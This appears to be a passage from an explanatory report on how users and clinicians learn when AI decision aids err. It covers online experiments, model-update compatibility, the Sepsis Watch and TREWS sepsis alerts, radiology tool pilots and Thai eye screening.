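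The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the game. On average, the workers' choices came closer to the best possible ones as the rounds went by. One worker had to learn that the system, Marvin, was wrong about all small circles. She learned this in steps, each consistent with what she had seen so far. After losing money on a small red circle, she stopped accepting Marvin's answers about small red circles but kept accepting those about small blue ones. She began to ignore colour only after further losses on both colours, and most of her mistakes came before round 45.

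Workers earned more when one combination of features was enough to describe the errors than when two were needed, and they generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Random errors also made learning harder. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying. This may also have removed some who tried but failed to learn, so the average improvement is probably larger than it would be with everyone included.

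The different results for Marvin and the baseball classifier fit this explanation. Marvin's errors depended on one or two visible combinations of features. The baseball classifier used 4,096 measurements of each picture, none of which had a name people would recognise, and players had 60 pictures from which to work out a pattern. A medical or policing system on trial is likely to be closer to the baseball classifier. People in both experiments also got a verdict after every decision, which users of a medical or policing system rarely do.

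People predict a system better when they have an independent way to notice its errors. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about information in a foreign language. Participants could rely on a machine translation of the speech or request a professional one. Someone with a good mental model would request the professional translation only when the machine translation had failed.

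Participants got better at judging the translations with practice, especially if they knew some of the original language. A transcript of the speech could also help. But they relied mainly on surface cues, which limited what they learned. Readers can spot a bad translation from clumsy wording, but they would probably miss a wrong date in a smooth sentence. Practice of this kind may make people better at catching one sort of error while they still miss a more serious sort.

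### Knowing how a system works and catching its mistakes

Explaining a system before the trial starts might shorten this learning. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Each wrote a job cover letter with an assistant that suggested how to continue a sentence. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use it. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced and filtered its suggestions. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

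The longer video improved people's understanding of how the assistant worked, according to a short quiz. But their letters needed more corrections per word, and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the letter's length, although the researchers had expected them to write better letters. They also found the assistant easier to use. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions, and human raters found the letters equally relevant, clear and appropriate in tone.

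Rismani and colleagues suggest, plausibly but on little evidence, that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much. The difference was in the opposite direction in their pilot with eight people, where 22% of the suggestions accepted by people with the short explanation were faulty, compared with 11% for those with the long one. In the main study, two-thirds of the people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the long one. The researchers found no sign that this explained the result, but a study of 48 people could easily miss such an effect. It is safer to conclude that explaining how the assistant works did not help people catch its mistakes.

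The longer video covered how the assistant produced suggestions, but knowing that a language model writes them does not help anyone spot a misspelled word. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* makes a related argument from a large online study of people who played a cooperative game with an AI. Players with more wins had better estimates of what the AI could do. They may have won because they understood it, or learned more about it because they played well. Either way, the researchers conclude that knowing the technology is not enough without studying how the system behaves.

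Even when people see how a system behaves, they may notice its overall error rate but make little use of which tasks it fails on. Generative AI often fails at things that people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected this pattern to discourage people from using AI. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written instruction. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

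People who had seen one failure offered 27 cents on average, those who had seen three offered 24, and those who had seen five offered 21. Failures on easy diagrams lowered the offers by about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could well be chance. The average offers do not show whether people had learned which diagrams the tool got wrong, since someone who had learned this might offer less for one kind of diagram and more for another.

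The offers also changed less than the tool's record did. A person who expected the same success rate as in the demonstration, and who wanted only to maximise her average winnings, would have offered up to 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents between one failure and five. The drop in the experiment was 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered the offers. But the small drop suggests that seeing ten results and a summary of the error rate only partly replaced what people already thought about such tools. Kocielnik's participants had reacted similarly to a dial that showed their email program's accuracy as 50%.

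### When a more accurate system makes a team worse

A single update can invalidate everything a user has learned about a system's errors. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue that an update can make a system more accurate but make its users perform worse. If the new version fails on cases where users have learned to trust the old one, they will accept its errors, and its improvements elsewhere may not make up for the loss.

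Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, and an update raises this to 90. Of the 80 cases that the old version got right, the new one gets only 72 right. It also gets 18 of the 20 old failures right. The compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version got right) = 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9.

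The system now makes eight errors on cases where users had learned to trust it. The payoffs from the Marvin game show how much these errors can matter to a user who knows exactly which 80 cases the old version handles correctly, accepts its answers on those and checks the other 20 herself.

| Version and user's behaviour | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
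| Old version, accepts the 80 familiar cases | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New version, accepts the same 80 cases | 72 | 8 | $1.60 |
| New version, accepts all 100 cases | 90 | 10 | $2.00 |
| New version, has learned its errors exactly | 90 | 0 | $3.60 |
| New version with a compatibility of 1, accepts the same 80 cases | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |

The update halves her earnings if she keeps her old habits. If she hears that the new version is 90% accurate and accepts every answer, she still earns less than before. She earns more only after she has learned where the new errors are, and each mistake she makes while learning costs her 16 cents. With a fully compatible update of the same accuracy, she would lose nothing while she learned. The result depends on the high penalty for accepting an error. If a wrong answer cost only as much as a right one earns, the incompatible update would still reduce her earnings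 at first, from $3.20 to $2.56, but accepting every answer would immediately restore them to $3.20.

Bansal and colleagues tested updates in three high-stakes domains and found that current training methods did not produce compatible ones. This is unsurprising, because ordinary training reduces the total amount of error and takes no account of which cases the previous version got right. They propose to change that by adding a penalty for new errors, which they call dissonance. If L is the new model's ordinary loss on a case (a number that grows as its answer gets worse), the training process minimises

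The loss for each case is L + λ × D, where D is L if the old model got the case right and 0 if not.

The weight λ sets how much compatibility matters. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. With λ = 1, a mistake on a case that the old model got right counts twice as much as the same mistake on a case it got wrong. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that a larger λ will probably raise compatibility but lower accuracy, because it forces the new model to make predictions similar to the old one's. Bansal and colleagues report that developers can use the penalty to make updates more compatible while keeping them accurate.

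The compatibility score is less useful where real cases are rare, because it counts every old success equally. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the system caught 16 of 20 real ones and issued 49 wrong alerts, so it was right 947 times. Suppose the organisation raises the threshold to spare its staff, and the system now catches 12 real cases and issues 20 wrong alerts. Its accuracy rises, with 972 cases right. It still gets 943 of the old 947 right, for a compatibility of 0.996, but the four new errors are all real cases that used to raise an alert. Staff would notice fewer wrong alerts, but their screens would not show the four real cases the system now missed. To find such a change, someone has to compare the two settings on cases with known outcomes and count the misses separately.

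An update during a trial, such as the change of algorithm in a British police trial of facial recognition, also makes the results harder to use. Figures that combine both versions don't accurately describe either one. Staff who started before the update may rely on habits that suited the old version, while those who joined later have seen only the new one. If the organisation records which version produced each alert, it can separate the figures. But the earlier staff still have to find the new errors, and they won't come across the new misses if they follow up only the alerts.

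## Sepsis alerts in two American hospitals

Doctors and nurses who work with sepsis alerts rarely get the prompt feedback that players in the Marvin game learned from. In sepsis, the body's overwhelming reaction to an infection damages tissue and can lead to organ failure and death. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a 2026 news brief from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses.

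Early warnings of sepsis are hard to check because no single test settles whether a patient has it. *An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock* describes sepsis as a group of symptoms rather than a single disease. The Sepsis-3 definition, which an international group agreed on in 2016, requires life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection. Critics think it detects sepsis late, as *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (2020) notes, and the American agency that runs Medicare was still using an older definition, based on signs of inflammation, to measure hospitals' care. An alert could therefore be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

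Treatment also makes it hard to tell whether an alert was correct. If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient stays well, either the alert was wrong or the treatment worked. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert hours before the first symptom has nothing to compare it with, whereas a radiologist using an imaging tool can look at the same scan.

### A phone call and an icon

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department, which has about 80,000 visits a year. Every hour, a machine learning model estimates how likely each patient is to meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within four hours. A tablet application shows each patient on a coloured card. Black means the patient already meets the definition, while red, orange and yellow mean high, medium and low risk.

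Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watch the cards from another part of the building. When a card is black or red, a nurse reads the patient's record and phones the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff order and complete the sepsis bundle, the standard set of tests and treatments. The nurses are the operators, and the doctors are the users.

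The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, comes from Johns Hopkins University in Maryland. At a 285-bed community hospital, it puts an icon next to a patient's name in the electronic record, and no one phones about the alert. A doctor can open the alert, look at the measurements behind it, and confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with seven emergency doctors and eight nurses at Duke, held between January and April 2019, starting four months after the launch. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews at the other hospital with 13 doctors and seven nurses, held between October 2018 and April 2019. All of them had used TREWS for at least six months. Participants in both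 studies volunteered, and neither study counted how many people held each belief, so the interviews can show what some staff came to think but not how common those beliefs were.

### What the doctors thought triggered the call

One emergency doctor at Duke said that blood cultures, which test the blood for bacteria, seemed "to weigh very heavily in the algorithm" behind Sepsis Watch's alerts. The doctor was ready to bet that every order for cultures would bring a phone call an hour later. Such a call was of little use, because a doctor who orders cultures is already thinking about infection. Other doctors also thought the model gave some inputs too much weight.

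The timing fits a system that recalculates every hour, but the pattern has other possible explanations. Doctors order cultures for patients who look infected, and the signs that worry them may raise the score whether or not anyone orders a test. The order might also count towards the hospital's definition of sepsis. A definition applied to electronic records needs some sign that a doctor suspected infection, and the Johns Hopkins researchers used doctors' orders for this. If Duke did the same, an order could turn a card black without any prediction. To tell these explanations apart, the doctor would have needed to compare these patients with similar ones for whom nobody had ordered cultures.

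Researchers at the University of Michigan later found good evidence for a similar suspicion about a different product, the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic supplies to hospitals that use its record software. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 adult patients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The researchers measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, so guessing would achieve 50%. The model achieved 87% using scores from the whole hospital stay. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that this fell to 63% with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

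Much of that model's apparent skill therefore came from what doctors had already done. Its training helps explain this, since a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says that the developers in effect trained it to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Duke doctor had guessed at a weakness that such systems can have and that an overall figure like 87% would not reveal. The Michigan result doesn't show that the doctor was right about Sepsis Watch, though, because that is a separate model.

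Some beliefs concerned the programme's purpose. Early on, doctors asked the nurses who they were and whether the calls were about lawsuits. They worried that if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis, the call could be used against them. One doctor imagined "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down and waiting to phone, and thought this had made the department more vigilant. At the Johns Hopkins hospital, several clinicians feared that regulators might use such systems to impose standard treatment even when a doctor disagreed.

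### A prediction heard as a diagnosis

Some doctors at Duke seem to have taken a red card to mean that the patient had sepsis now, although it is a forecast for the next four hours. One nurse described doctors who would not treat because the patient's vital signs were stable. The nurse said the programme's purpose was "to catch it before it's unstable". Doctors asked another nurse why the system showed a high risk when the patient did not look septic.

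Examining the patient is a fair way to test a diagnosis but a much weaker way to test a prediction, because a patient who will have sepsis at four o'clock may look well at noon. A doctor who judges a red card by the patient's present condition will count the earliest warnings, which should be the most valuable, as false alarms. She may never learn of the mistake if the patient has moved to a ward by the time sepsis develops.

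Duke had tried to prevent this by telling doctors about the programme in faculty meetings and by email, and by showing examples in which the model had detected sepsis hours before the clinical diagnosis. But the calls made the mistake easy. During the six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025). If the nurses phoned about all of them, two calls in three concerned patients who already met the definition. One nurse usually said that the patient had come up as "high risk for sepsis" and then asked, "Are you thinking sepsis?" For a red card, it would have been better to ask what the doctor expected over the next four hours than to ask for a diagnosis.

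Sandhu and colleagues concluded that the doctors did not understand that the model was predictive, but the clearest account of this confusion comes from a nurse. A doctor who understood the prediction could still decide to wait, since unnecessary antibiotics have risks too. Even doctors who did not trust an alert reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner, which is a sensible response to a prediction.

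### Nurses asked to explain the score

When doctors asked why a patient was at high risk, the nurses could not tell them, because Sepsis Watch gives no reasons for its scores. One nurse said that the colour was all she or he had. Dutch police intelligence staff who pass on crime forecasts are in a similar position. Duke's nurses made up for the missing reasons by reading the patient's record and opening the call with details from it, such as a cough or a laboratory test that the doctor had already ordered. This showed the doctor that the nurse knew the case, but it could also have led the doctor to mistake the details the nurse had chosen for the model's reasons.

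Some nurses were uncomfortable phoning about a patient whose record was still nearly empty, and waited for more information. Sandhu and colleagues point out that the model's predictions were already good in the first hour after a patient arrived, so waiting shortened the warning. More patients were probably also visibly ill by the time the nurses called, which would have strengthened the doctors' impression that Sepsis Watch told them about sepsis they could already see.

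An explanation that satisfies doctors may not help nurses, and vice versa. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024), Blythe, Naicker and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors in Brisbane about a warning score that hospital software calculates from vital signs. The doctors found the scores arbitrary and preferred the probability of a particular event, such as heart or lung failure. The nurses were more interested in what to do at each score. The researchers suggest that the two groups differ because nurses receive the alerts and doctors have to respond to them.

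### Cut-offs carried over from the old alert

Before TREWS, staff at the Johns Hopkins hospital used a sepsis alert based on a fixed rule. It appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation throughout the body and one for organ dysfunction. Clinicians found it unreliable, and everyone interviewed preferred TREWS. One doctor complained that the older alert kept prompting for the same blood test after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

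Most of the clinicians could not say how TREWS's logic differed from the old alert's, and they often attributed the improvement to the larger number of measurements. Others assumed that TREWS, like the old alert, checked whether each measurement had passed a set limit. In fact, its developers had trained a model on five years of records from three hospitals. The model combines a patient's history and current condition into one risk score, so what a measurement means can depend on the rest of the record.

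This mistake is understandable, because the staff had carried over an idea from a tool they knew and the TREWS screen did little to correct it. The screen listed the measurements that went into the score and starred the most important ones, so it could easily look like a list of values outside their limits. The version they used also had a fixed condition, which was that it issued no alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Someone who expected alerts to follow cut-offs would therefore have been partly right about when they appeared. She would have been less prepared for an alert on a patient whose measurements were each only slightly abnormal, and might have dismissed it as a fault. Henry and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict alerts, so their interviews do not show how often the wrong idea led to a wrong expectation.

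### Who heard about the results

At Duke, the nurses had a better opinion of Sepsis Watch than the doctors did, and the two groups had seen different evidence. The team that introduced the system gave the nurses data on its success, and some nurses also saw patients with Sepsis Watch alerts later arrive in their own intensive care unit. The doctors knew the system mostly through the phone calls. They remembered false alarms, for example in patients with a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and several asked for feedback on the system's performance and on cases that it had caught but they had missed.

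The results may explain only part of the difference. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop the programme, compared with one of the seven doctors. The nurses enjoyed the detective work and took pride in the new role, whereas the doctors had to put up with the interruptions. One doctor described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". The doctors also believed that they were already good at spotting sepsis and that the system would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with fewer resources.

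The feedback that the doctors wanted would not have included the patients whom the system missed. Cases that a doctor missed and the system caught are successes for the system, and so are patients whom a nurse sees in intensive care after an alert. Sandhu and colleagues recommend this sort of feedback to build trust, and it probably would. They also say that hospitals should aim for the right amount of trust rather than the most, so staff would need to hear about the system's misses too.

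One Duke doctor had received no call from Sepsis Watch about at least two patients who went to intensive care. The doctor did not know whether the model had given them low scores, a nurse had decided to wait, or the nurse had phoned while the doctor was resuscitating someone else. These failures look the same from the emergency department, so the doctor learned that the programme could miss patients, but not whether the fault lay with the model or with the people who passed on its output.

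### The cases without an alert

Published figures for TREWS suggest how much its users do not see. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analysed its use at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and the system flagged 82% of sepsis cases.

Suppose clinicians evaluate 100 alerts and confirm 38. If these 38 are 82% of all the sepsis cases, there were about 46 cases in total (38 ÷ 0.82), so about eight patients had sepsis but no alert. A doctor who reviews her alerts gets selective feedback, because she sees the 38 she confirmed and the 62 she did not, but not the eight missed cases.

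This is only an illustration, because the two rates have different bases. The 38% is a share of evaluated alerts and depends on clinicians' judgments at the time, while the 82% is a share of the patients who met a definition of sepsis that the researchers applied to the records afterwards. The table compares the two rates. The rounded numbers are estimates from the published counts and percentages.

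| | Met the definition of sepsis afterwards | Did not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Alert, clinician did not confirm sepsis | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |
| Alert, no evaluation | about 400 | about 2,900 |
| No alert | 1,772 | 436,056 |

TREWS missed 1,772 sepsis cases by the researchers' definition, or about six for every 100 evaluated alerts. Only half of the alerts clinicians confirmed were for patients who met that definition. Clinicians did not confirm about 2,200 alerts for patients who met it, which is more than the number of cases the system missed.

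Some of those 2,200 patients may not yet have had sepsis when the doctor saw them. Doctors use the TREWS page to record whether the patient currently has sepsis, so they may dismiss an alert that was a correct early warning. If a hospital used these answers to measure precision, it would wrongly count such warnings as false alarms, mistaking a prediction for a diagnosis as a doctor might.

The missed cases are also hard to find in a deliberate search. They make up about one in 250 of the patients without an alert, so a quality team that checked the records of 100 such patients at random would find no missed case about two times in three. The team would do better to start with patients treated for sepsis and check whether they had an alert. But this would miss patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, so the team would also need to check some deaths and unexpected transfers to intensive care.

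### An alert that waits for symptoms

At Johns Hopkins, clinicians' expectations led the developers to change TREWS. Doctors wanted to check each alert against the patient's condition, and under treatment guidelines they were supposed to act on particular symptoms. Clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team explained this to the developers, who then had TREWS issue an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared.

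Such an alert arrives when part of the Sepsis-3 definition may already apply, which makes it easier to verify but less of an early warning. Duke kept its prediction and had to convince doctors that a stable patient might be in danger, whereas the TREWS developers moved the alert closer to the diagnosis doctors were used to making. Henry and colleagues think the delay probably helped staff trust the system.

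The interviews and the adoption figures do not show how many hours of warning the hospital gave up, or how many of the earlier alerts would have been right. The staff could not learn this from their work either, because they never saw the alerts the system held back. The developers could find out by running a version without the delay in the background and comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients. They already ran TREWS in the background before each launch to check how many alerts it would produce.

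The interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared. Some suggested evidence from a clinical trial. Others said they would have to see a patient diagnosed with sepsis after an alert had been dismissed. The adoption study suggests where a hospital could look for such cases. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with sepsis who were younger or lacked key symptoms, and alerts that came in the evening or at night.

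### Whether staff need to understand the model

Henry and colleagues conclude that clinicians can come to trust a machine learning system without a deep understanding of it. None of their interviewees fully understood TREWS, and one doctor thought it was enough to know that the tool used machine learning and "does data mining". The interviewees did not think knowing its reasoning in a particular case would change their decisions. Instead, they had formed an idea of how it behaved by watching it with different kinds of patients, and relied on colleagues' recommendations and published studies.

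Some evidence supports this. Clinicians at the five hospitals evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, whereas earlier studies of such tools typically reported response rates of 6% to 45%. Experience with a simpler tool at Duke also suggests that showing how a tool works is not enough. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a general warning score that adds up points for seven measurements and shows the points for each. Nurses ignored its alerts 86% of the time, and said in discussion groups that they did not understand how the score worked or what to do with it.

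However, the interviews were about trust and use, and nobody tested whether TREWS users could tell when it was wrong. TREWS also waited for symptoms that a doctor could check, so doctors had less need to understand it. At Duke, an alert could come before any symptom, so doctors who did not know what the score predicted had a reason to ignore it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) describes a study of 21 hospital leaders at 15 American medical centres, which found more distrust and confusion about machine learning alerts than about rule-based ones.

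Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in TREWS. Suchi Saria, who co-wrote both the interview study and the adoption study, founded Bayesian Health, which sells the system, and owns shares in it. She, Katharine Henry and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to income under a licence agreement, and the university also owns shares. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but a company benefits if its customers don't need to understand its product. Researchers without such ties should repeat the interviews at hospitals where the system was less popular.

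The claim seems reasonable if it means that nurses and doctors can do without the details of the calculation. They still need to know what the score predicts, how often it is right and which patients it misses. The interviewees cared about some of this. One emergency doctor wanted to know which patients the developers had tested the system on, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own.

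### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Staff now have a second set of performance figures for TREWS, which looks much less favourable than the first. On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis device, which CIDRAP identifies as the commercial form of TREWS. The FDA's summary (2026) describes a study of 7,732 hospital stays, 233 of them with sepsis. A computer first screened out the stays that clearly involved no sepsis, and doctors who did not know its results judged the rest.

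The device flagged 185 of the 233 stays with sepsis, or 79.4%. The company's target was for the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval to be above 80%, but the lower bound was 74.2%. The FDA still cleared the device, based on the evidence as a whole. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, even afterward, so the 79.4% does not measure how often the device gave an early warning.

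Only 11.7% of the flags were right, compared with the 38% of alerts that clinicians had confirmed. Part of the gap comes from how flags were counted. One patient could have several flags, and a flag on a patient with sepsis counted as wrong if it fell outside the 24 hours. The device correctly flagged 185 hospital stays with sepsis and wrongly flagged 784 without it, so about 19% were right when counted by stay. Unless someone explains what each figure counts, a nurse who has read the 38% figure will expect far more from much the same product than one who has read the 11.7% figure.

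Bayesian Health's device is also relevant to the Duke doctor's complaint about blood cultures. The FDA compared it with an earlier product that was only for patients whose doctors had already ordered a culture. The new device monitors every adult patient, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. But its inputs include procedures, medications and requests for specialist advice, so some of its flags may still follow a doctor's suspicions.

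How much such alerts help patients remains uncertain. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) points out that the study was observational and so cannot show that the alert caused the difference. Clinicians may respond faster to clear cases, and those patients might have done better anyway.

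*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of 11 studies, found only three that measured outcomes in real care. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of the others. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review from July 2026, found that studies are inconsistent in reporting who receives an alert and what score should make that person act. Without those details, a hospital that wants to copy a successful system cannot tell whether its doctors would learn of an alert from a nurse's phone call or from an icon.

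## Medical imaging tools in an American hospital and Thai clinics

Radiologists can check an imaging tool's answer against the scan, but two radiologists may read the same scan differently. In an American hospital, doctors trying out five radiology tools had to decide what "accurate" meant when nobody could be sure of the right answer. People may also disagree about whether a photograph is too dark to read. In Thailand, eye-screening software rejected many of the photographs nurses took as "ungradable", including some that the nurses thought they could read.

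### What the accuracy figures measured

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied the American hospital, which they call Urbanside, from January to November 2019. They observed 31 meetings about the tools and held 22 interviews. The 23 people they call managers were radiologists who also shaped the department's decisions about AI, and most of them still read scans daily or weekly.

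The managers first looked at each tool's AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well a tool ranks patients by risk. The University of Michigan researchers used the same measure to test Epic's sepsis model. Radiologists learn to judge scanners and other equipment by AUC, so they knew it long before these tools arrived. The managers expected a tool with an AUC close to 1 to make nearly perfect diagnoses in practice.

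An AUC summarizes a tool's performance across all possible thresholds, so it does not show how many cases the tool will miss, or how many false alerts it will issue, at the one threshold a hospital uses. It also depends on the ground truth, which is somebody's earlier decision about which patients have the disease.

When the managers first asked about the ground truth, they mainly wanted to know who had supplied it. One said she would trust the bone age tool more if experienced paediatric radiologists had labelled its images than if college students had. The developers' published materials often listed the labellers' qualifications and years of experience, and the managers found these reassuring enough to go ahead with pilots. The hospital then had to produce its own labels.

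| Tool | Score reported by its developers | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines of brain tumours | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 for agreement within 12 months | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
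| Sorting of chest X-rays by urgency | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's judgment |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's judgment |

The scores for brain tumours measure how well two outlines overlap, but the managers used them in much the same way as an AUC.

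All five tools did worse in the pilots than the managers had expected. When the managers projected one of the brain tumour tool's outlines on a screen, one complained that it "takes half the scalp with it". Lebovitz and colleagues give no scores for the pilots, so we cannot tell how far performance fell.

### How labels change a tool's apparent accuracy

An outline that includes the scalp is wrong regardless of the labels. The brain tumour tool's developers had worked with clean, research-grade images, but the hospital's scans were messier, which may explain some of the tool's failures.

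The bone age results are harder to interpret. To estimate how far a child's skeleton has developed, a radiologist compares an X-ray of the hand with reference pictures in an atlas. Hospitals use different atlases and methods, and the same radiologist may estimate a different age from the same X-ray on another day. One manager wondered whether the tool had learned a different standard from the one taught at Urbanside. If so, its estimates could differ from those of Urbanside's doctors even though it was working as its developers had trained it to.

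Mistakes in the labels can also make a good tool look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show cancer, and a radiologist labels 90% of the cancers and 90% of the healthy scans correctly. She will label 180 scans as cancer, but only 90 of them will show it. A tool that was right about every scan would match 900 of her labels, so it would appear to be 90% accurate, while a tool that copied all her mistakes would appear to be 100% accurate. The perfect tool's apparent sensitivity would be only 50%, because it would flag 90 of the 180 scans she labelled as cancer.

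This matters most for the two breast tools, because the hospital tested them against weaker labels than their developers had used. The developers relied largely on biopsies and follow-up, while the hospital used one radiologist's judgment for most cases. Lebovitz and colleagues note that initial mammograms miss up to 12% of breast cancers in the United States. A poor result in the pilot could therefore mean that the tool, the radiologist, or both were wrong. One manager said there had been many cases of each with the mammogram tool. Another objected that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was right.

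The mammogram tool's reported advantage over radiologists was 0.11 in AUC, but the radiologists in the developers' comparison had not looked at patients' earlier mammograms. The developers left these out so that people and software would work from the same images. In ordinary practice, radiologists would regard skipping them as malpractice. Because the developers' labels came from biopsies, the omission probably lowered the radiologists' score without affecting the labels.

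Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointing pilots by distinguishing "know-what", the answers experts give, from "know-how", the practices they use to reach those answers. Labels record a diagnosis but not how the expert reached it by comparing old scans, considering the patient's history and talking with a colleague. This distinction explains well why the managers stopped trusting the published scores, but less convincingly why the tools did badly, since a tool can work differently from an expert and still be right. To show that the missing know-how caused the errors, the hospital would have needed to compare the tools' answers with biopsies or later outcomes.

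### From "accurate" to "better than what we do now"

By the end, the managers were judging each tool by the consequences of its mistakes in a particular job and by how good the existing method was, instead of looking for a single measure of accuracy. One manager called the current way of measuring brain tumours "horrible" and thought almost anything would be better. Another was content for the chest tool to mark too many X-rays as urgent, as long as it did not miss the truly urgent ones.

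The managers also changed what "abnormal" meant for the chest tool. Its developers had counted cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, as abnormal, but the hospital relabelled it as normal, which changed the number of X-rays that moved up the queue. The hospital needed "abnormal" to mean that a doctor should read the X-ray sooner, whereas the developers had used it to describe what the X-ray showed.

Urbanside continued to explore the brain tumour, bone age and chest tools, while the future of the two breast tools was unclear. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the evaluation gave managers a better sense of each tool's risks and benefits. But managers may have hesitated over the breast tools partly because a biopsy can show that such a tool was wrong. Radiologists have no independent way to confirm a bone age or the exact edge of a tumour, so it is hard to show decisively that a tool for either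 job has failed.

Other considerations were that the ultrasound tool could slow doctors down, because they had to draw a box around each lesion in two views, and that the head of the department had already approved the chest tool. Managers hoped that the bone age and brain tumour tools would save time, but the pilots had not measured this, so the managers' judgment that the benefits outweighed the risks was partly a guess.

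Doctors could still discover the chest X-ray tool's errors because it only changed the order of the queue. If it marked an urgent X-ray as normal, a radiologist would eventually read it, though the delay could harm the patient. When doctors look only at patients with sepsis alerts, the cases the system misses can stay hidden.

### Photographs that nurses could read

Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Google offered software that could assess a photograph in less than ten minutes.

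In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses used the system. Over eight months they regularly visited 11 clinics, where they watched screenings and interviewed nurses. Beede worked for Google, but many of the findings were unflattering to its product, so the company's interest seems unlikely to have produced them.

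Before the software arrived, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks, and typically got the results one or two weeks later. They sent some worrying photographs by instant message and usually waited days for an answer. Most nurses felt they could tell whether a patient had the disease, but not how severe it was. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

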